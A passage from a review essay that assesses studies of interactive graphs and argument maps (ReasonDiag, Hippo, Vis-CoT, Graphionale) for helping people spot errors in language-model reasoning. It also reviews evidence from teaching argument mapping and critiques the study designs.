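Chen and colleagues then introduced ReasonDiag to 16 people, let them explore it and asked them to diagnose the digits and baseball traces. Participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the answer was correct. The paper concludes that the system helps people diagnose errors "compared to reading plain texts alone", but no participant did the tasks with plain text, and the paper does not report how many of the 16 found the errors. The ratings show that people liked the system, and the two cases show that it can lead someone to the source of an error, but neither shows that a reader would find more errors with it or find them faster.

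Participants gave the display its lowest rating, 5.44, for how clearly the overview showed the spread of errors. When one step affected many later ones, the lines between them became cluttered, and one participant found it "impossible to tell which node connects to which". Readers most need a graph for long traces, which also produce the most lines. Chen and colleagues plan to reduce the clutter by merging simple operations into single nodes, though this would remove some detail.

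Finding the faulty step was also easier than explaining it. Participants could confirm a factual error immediately from the evidence in the pop-up window, but for a logical error they had to reconstruct the argument themselves. One said that finding the cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Several wanted the system to suggest a correction as well as mark the error.

Many users could not apply ReasonDiag to a full trace. According to Chen and colleagues, as of March 2026 the interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI displayed only summaries of their models' reasoning. ReasonDiag can analyse a summary if it has enough steps, but the graph would not show errors in steps that the summary leaves out.

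### Control, understanding and trust

Other studies of interactive graphs mostly measured outcomes other than errors found. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Hippo, which arranges a model's reasoning as a tree of topics and pauses to ask the user for missing information. The tree links topics to their subtopics, so it does not show which conclusion depends on which premise. The 16 participants used both Hippo and a version with editable text to think through personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents struggle with money.

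On a seven-point scale, participants' sense of control rose from 4.19 with text to 5.75 with Hippo, and their awareness of the model's assumptions rose from 4.69 to 6.25. These results are useful for a tool that helps people think through a decision, but the dilemmas had no correct answer, so the study could not test whether people noticed mistakes. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, while their caution towards the model's response did not change significantly. Seven said Hippo had made them more cautious, and seven said it had made them less cautious.

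Hippo's pauses may explain part of the difference. One participant skimmed the text version in less than a minute but paid more attention to the tree because it kept prompting them for input. As with iGraph, isolating the effect of the tree would require a text version with the same prompts.

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) lets users delete a faulty step and add a new one, and the model continues from there. In a study with 24 participants, accuracy on GSM8K was 91.7% with Vis-CoT and 74.8% with the standard trace. On a set of planning tasks, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 92.0%, and the average time per task fell from 410.5 to 285.2 seconds. Pather and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences.

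These figures measure what people and the model achieved together after corrections, not how many errors people found. Users of the standard trace could only accept the answer or have the model start again, so they couldn't correct errors they spotted. The gain may come entirely from being able to edit. A fair comparison would give both groups the same editing tools and show the graph to only one.

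For an ordinary trace, Vis-CoT's graph also contains no more information about dependencies than the text does, because it links each step to the next regardless of their content. This works in the paper's main example, where a model counting the legs of a farmer's animals correctly gets 98 and then adds two for the farmer. Deleting that addition also removes the wrong total of 100 and leaves the 98. In the pens example, though, deleting step 1 would remove everything after it, including the correction in step 3 and the right answer. A graph with real dependencies would remove only steps 1 and 2. The study also needs independent confirmation because its reference list gives wrong authors for well-known papers, including the one that introduced Tree of Thoughts, a method for exploring several lines of reasoning.

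Evaluations of two other systems do not show whether they help people find errors. In *ReTrace* (2025), participants wrote better summaries of a model's strategy with visualisations than with the raw trace, and described more of the ways the model had checked its work. Knowing where a model checked itself could help an auditor decide where to look, but the summaries do not show whether participants would have noticed a wrong step. Li, Shareghi and Collier (2025) state in *ReasonGraph* that their graphs improve error detection, but their evaluation covers how reliably the software reads a model's output, how fast it draws the graph and how easily people can use it.

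Vis-CoT also raised users' trust from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5. Pather and colleagues present this as a benefit, but users may miss more errors if higher trust leads them to check less carefully. According to *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026), reasoning traces made people more likely to accept a model's answers, correct or not.

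## Argument maps: when a graph improves or worsens human judgement

The iGraph experiment did not establish that arrows between steps help readers find errors. Philosophy teachers have used similar arrows for decades in argument maps, diagrams that link premises and objections to the conclusions they support or oppose, and their students generally learn to reason better. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such maps also help people judge a language model's arguments by showing the same arguments as maps to some people and as text to others. The maps improved judgement on verbal puzzles but worsened it on visual ones.

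### How an argument map works

Each box in an argument map contains one claim, and each arrow runs from a reason to the claim it supports or opposes. *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy, 2004) gives the example of "Socrates is mortal", which rests on "Socrates is human" and "All humans are mortal". These two premises share one arrow because neither supports the conclusion alone. Drawing two separate arrows, the most common student mistake, would mean that either premise was enough. Argument maps therefore distinguish joint from redundant support, while most graphs of reasoning traces draw both the same way.

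Students learn simple rules for checking a map, such as that every important word in a conclusion must also appear in each reason for it. "Socrates is mortal because Socrates is human" breaks this rule because "mortal" is missing from the reason, so the student has to look for the missing premise. Twardy found that students who had memorized the rule still failed to apply it for about half the semester. They usually left out the premise their argument most depended on, probably because they filled it in mentally without noticing. Someone reading a model's reasoning can fill a gap in the same way.

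### What students gain from practice

*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses that taught mapping and tested students before and after. Scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and by 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. For comparison, van Gelder cites gains of 0.11 from a semester at college and 0.34 from critical-thinking teaching in general. The comparison is rough because those figures come from other reviews, which covered different students and tests. Nobody had yet run a large randomised trial.

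Van Gelder had also developed one of the main mapping courses and its software, and had taught every class at Melbourne since the university adopted them. His enthusiasm might therefore explain the results there. To test this, Twardy, an inexperienced teacher from another university, took over a class of about 135 students. They gained 0.72 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 in earlier years. The method apparently works without its inventor in charge, although van Gelder still led two of the nine discussion groups and the study had no control group.

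Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, compared 105 first-year Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar with a control group of 56 students. The seminar students mapped arguments from published philosophy and received feedback every week. By the end, they answered an average of 2.6 more questions correctly on a reasoning section of the US law-school admission test (LSAT) than they had at the start, while the control students improved by 0.5. The difference of 2.1 questions (0.71 standard deviations) falls to 1.5 after adjusting for the seminar students' slightly lower starting scores.

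The researchers also had a grader score essays without knowing who wrote them. The 15 essays from seminar students scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than 44 from a lecture course. However, the researchers could not randomly assign students to the seminar. The seminar was also designed to provide at least ten hours of practice a week, while the control students received no training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the practice.

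The gains reported in earlier studies may be overstated, because most of those studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, whose two versions share some questions and are not equally difficult. In other recent studies, students who took both this test and a set of LSAT questions gained only a third as much on the LSAT questions.

*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2011) reports a smaller trial, which divided 81 psychology students into a mapping group, a group that wrote hierarchical outlines and a control group. After eight weeks, the mapping group did better than the control group on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outlining group did better than the control group on analysis and inductive reasoning. Mapping and outlining did not differ significantly. Much of the benefit may come from taking arguments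 apart, with or without a diagram, but groups of about 27 are too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two methods.

### Building a map and reading one

The gains from these courses are weak evidence that a finished map helps an auditor. Students in the courses build their own maps, have a teacher correct them, and then take a test without a map, whereas an auditor has to find the errors in a map that a machine has drawn. The instructors at Princeton rarely explained the readings because they wanted students to work out the structure themselves. Someone who is given a finished map skips that work, including choosing which unstated premises to add.

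Reading a finished map seems to help memory more than understanding. *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory and comprehension performance* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports an experiment in which 131 students had ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, as either a map or text. In a lecture hall, those with the map scored 8.0 out of 28 on a memory test, compared with 5.8 for those with text. But they were no better at saying whether a statement supported or opposed the main claim. Both groups did little better than guessing on this second test, so it may have been too hard to reveal a difference. In another experiment with a different argument, the map again helped immediately, but its advantage was no longer significant a week later.

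*A critical review of argument visualization tools* (van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues) examined experiments on four programs for drawing arguments and found that many lacked a proper control group. In one well-controlled experiment, pairs of students organised the evidence on a scientific problem in a table, a graph or plain text. Results did not differ significantly between the three formats, though the table users did best on average.

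A finished map can also be more persuasive than text. In a pilot study, *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma had Americans read an argument for a wall on the Mexican border. Opponents of the wall rated the prose version as less intelligent than supporters did, but this gap disappeared with a map. Opponents also moved 0.28 points towards supporting the wall on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.06 points after reading the prose, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. A jumbled map that placed the same claims in meaningless positions had no such effect, so people were responding to more than an impressive diagram.

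Cullen and Sharma think the map made people less biased because it made the argument easier to follow. That is welcome if the argument is good, but if a model draws a clear map for a wrong answer, the same effect could help mislead an auditor.

### How Graphionale writes a map

Graphionale starts from a question and an answer, which may be right or wrong. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then produces both formats in three stages:

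1. The model writes an argument map for the answer. Each node contains one claim, each arrow marks support or an objection, and the last node states the answer. Objections typically rule out the other options, so the map does not contain the two-way attacks discussed in the section on cycles.
2. The model shortens each node, usually to two short phrases and the relation between them. For example, a sentence ruling out three options because of their size becomes "choices 0,3,7", "eliminated by", "size mismatch". Readers can hover over a node to see the full sentence, and can fold branches away.
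3. The model turns the full sentences of the same map into text with headings and bullet points.

The nodes are short because ten people who tried an early version complained that whole sentences in the boxes made them feel they were reading the text again. One suggested a limit of three or four layers, with three to five nodes in each.

The text is generated from the map, so both formats contain the same claims and the comparison is fairer than the one between iGraph and plain text. But the map differs from the text in its colours, short nodes and folding branches as well as its arrows, so the experiment cannot isolate the arrows' effect. The text is also much tidier than an ordinary reasoning trace, with no false starts or repetition.

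### Text and maps on two kinds of puzzle

Wang and colleagues recruited 223 people online and randomly assigned each to one format and one kind of puzzle. The results cover the 204 who passed the attention checks. In one verbal puzzle, participants used a list of someone's activities that day to work out when that person could have gone to the park. In the visual puzzles, they chose the shape that completed a pattern in a grid.

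Each participant solved 15 puzzles, of which five were easy and ten hard. They gave a first answer, read the model's argument (its rationale) and then gave a final answer. Ten rationales argued for the right answer and five for a wrong one. The researchers used four measures:

- Over-trust is the share of wrong rationales that the participant followed.
- Error correction is the share of wrong rationales after which the participant gave the right answer. Rejecting a wrong answer is not enough, since the participant may choose another wrong one.
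- Under-trust is the share of correct rationales that the participant rejected.
- Appropriate trust is the share of all rationales that the participant handled correctly, by accepting right ones and rejecting wrong ones.

The table gives the difference between map and text in percentage points. The approximate figures follow from the paper's estimates of how much the effects differed between verbal and visual puzzles.

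| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 | About +11, not significant |
| Error correction | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Under-trust | About +2.6, not significant | +18.6 |
| Appropriate trust | About +3, not significant | −16.5 |

With the map, an average participant would follow about 0.7 fewer of the five wrong rationales on verbal puzzles. The benefit was mostly on hard puzzles, where over-trust fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2. But only one of the five wrong rationales came with an easy puzzle, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether maps help people catch errors on easy ones. A few unusual puzzles could also have affected the results considerably, as in the deletion test by Levy and colleagues.

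As with iGraph, the map's value depends on how often the model is wrong, which was a third of the time in this experiment. If the estimates for verbal puzzles are correct, the fall in over-trust would outweigh the rise in under-trust only when more than about 15% of rationales are wrong. That threshold is very uncertain because the true rise in under-trust could be zero.

On visual puzzles, the map made people worse at using right and wrong rationales alike, so appropriate trust fell by 16.5 points.

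### People rated the less useful format more highly

On verbal puzzles, map users were 0.76 points less satisfied than text users on a seven-point scale and found the format more demanding. On visual puzzles, map users also reported more effort, but they were 0.74 points more satisfied and found the rationales more helpful. Participants thus gave better ratings to the format that led to worse decisions. No participant tried both formats, so the ratings show differences between groups, not which format people would choose after using both.

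Noticing errors may have made people less satisfied. Among verbal map users, 22.8% linked their confidence in the design to whether the model's reasoning was accurate, compared with 5.9% of visual map users. One wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic". Developers who relied on user ratings, the main evidence for ReasonDiag and Hippo, would have chosen the less useful format for both kinds of puzzle.

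The researchers also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Across both kinds of puzzle, each additional standard deviation on this scale was associated with the map reducing over-trust by about 14 more points but increasing under-trust, the rejection of correct answers, by about 7 more. Because there were twice as many correct rationales as wrong ones, these changes nearly cancelled out, and need for cognition made no significant difference to the share of rationales that people handled correctly. The map seems to have made people who enjoy effortful thinking more sceptical without making them better at telling correct rationales from wrong ones.

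### Why the effect reversed

Wang and colleagues argue that a diagram helps when its structure matches the problem. A verbal puzzle consists of statements, so a reader can follow the arrows and check one inference at a time. In a visual puzzle, the evidence is in the picture, so someone who reads that the shapes on the left cycle through medium, small and large has to find that pattern in the grid while keeping track of the map. Participants asked for colour-coded tracks and for highlights in the picture. The map also did harm on easy visual puzzles, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

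The researchers also suggest that the map gave people a false sense of understanding. Map users spent an average of 28.2 seconds on each visual puzzle, compared with 36.7 for text users, yet rated the rationales as more helpful. This can only be part of the explanation, because map users rejected more of the correct answers. If the map had merely made rationales look convincing, they would have accepted more of the correct answers as well as more of the wrong ones. The additional rejections suggest that they found the map confusing or checked it less carefully.

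The kind of error may matter as much as the kind of puzzle. Before the experiment, the researchers checked 180 maps, of which 60 supported wrong answers. Half of these had a wrong conclusion based on valid evidence, mostly in verbal puzzles, while 43% contained false evidence, especially in visual ones. The wrong rationales in the experiment reflected this pattern.

The arrows in an argument map help a reader notice that a conclusion does not follow from its premises. They help much less when a premise is false, because the reader has to check the premise against the original puzzle. People who used maps on verbal puzzles may have faced more of the errors that a map helps readers notice. Researchers could test this with rationales that misquote a clue in a verbal puzzle, and rationales that describe the picture in a visual puzzle correctly but draw the wrong conclusion.

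This would not explain why people rejected correct answers to visual puzzles, but the short nodes might. One example in the system's instructions is "color progression: 31 → 59 → 87", where the numbers are shades of grey that nobody could read off a picture. Text users saw the full sentences, while map users had to hover over each node to read them. Even the full sentences could not always be checked, since 8% of the maps for correct answers contained claims about visual details that the researchers could not verify. Testing a map with full sentences in the boxes would show how much harm the shortening did.

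Diagrams do not help with every verbal problem. *How Diagrams Can Improve Reasoning* reports experiments with puzzles such as "Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both". Diagrams made no difference in a preliminary study. The main experiment used a new design that made the alternative possibilities more explicit, and people responded about 35 seconds faster and drew nearly 30% more valid conclusions than with verbal premises. An argument map may be more useful to an auditor if it shows what would have to be true for another answer to be right, as well as what supports the answer given.

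Differences between the groups could also have affected the size of the results. Each of the four groups had only 46 to 57 people, and some groups may have been better at the puzzles than others. Participants gave a first answer before they saw the rationale, but the four measures use only their final answers. Comparing the first and final answers would show how much each format changed people's minds, and in which direction.

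### A case for an answer chosen in advance

Graphionale's model received the answer first and then wrote an argument for it. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to two presentations of an argument. It cannot show whether a map matches the computation that produced an answer, because the maps did not come from one. Even if the pens model had copied 77 from a note in the margin, Graphionale could produce a correct map of the multiplication and the addition.

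The errors may also have been easier to spot than those in a real trace. A model that has to defend a wrong answer must introduce a flaw somewhere in the argument, and the researchers found almost no such flaws in the maps for correct answers. In a real trace, however, a flaw does not settle whether the answer is wrong, as in the pens example. The participants also judged only the answers and, unlike the students who used iGraph, did not have to identify the faulty step, which someone debugging a trace must do.

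A test closer to auditing would draw the maps from real traces, check a sample of the arrows by intervention, and compare the maps with the original text. It could also borrow an exercise from the teaching study by Cullen and colleagues, who started their students on maps with blank boxes to fill in. An auditor could fill in the missing premise in a model's map before seeing the model's version, then investigate any box where the two disagree.
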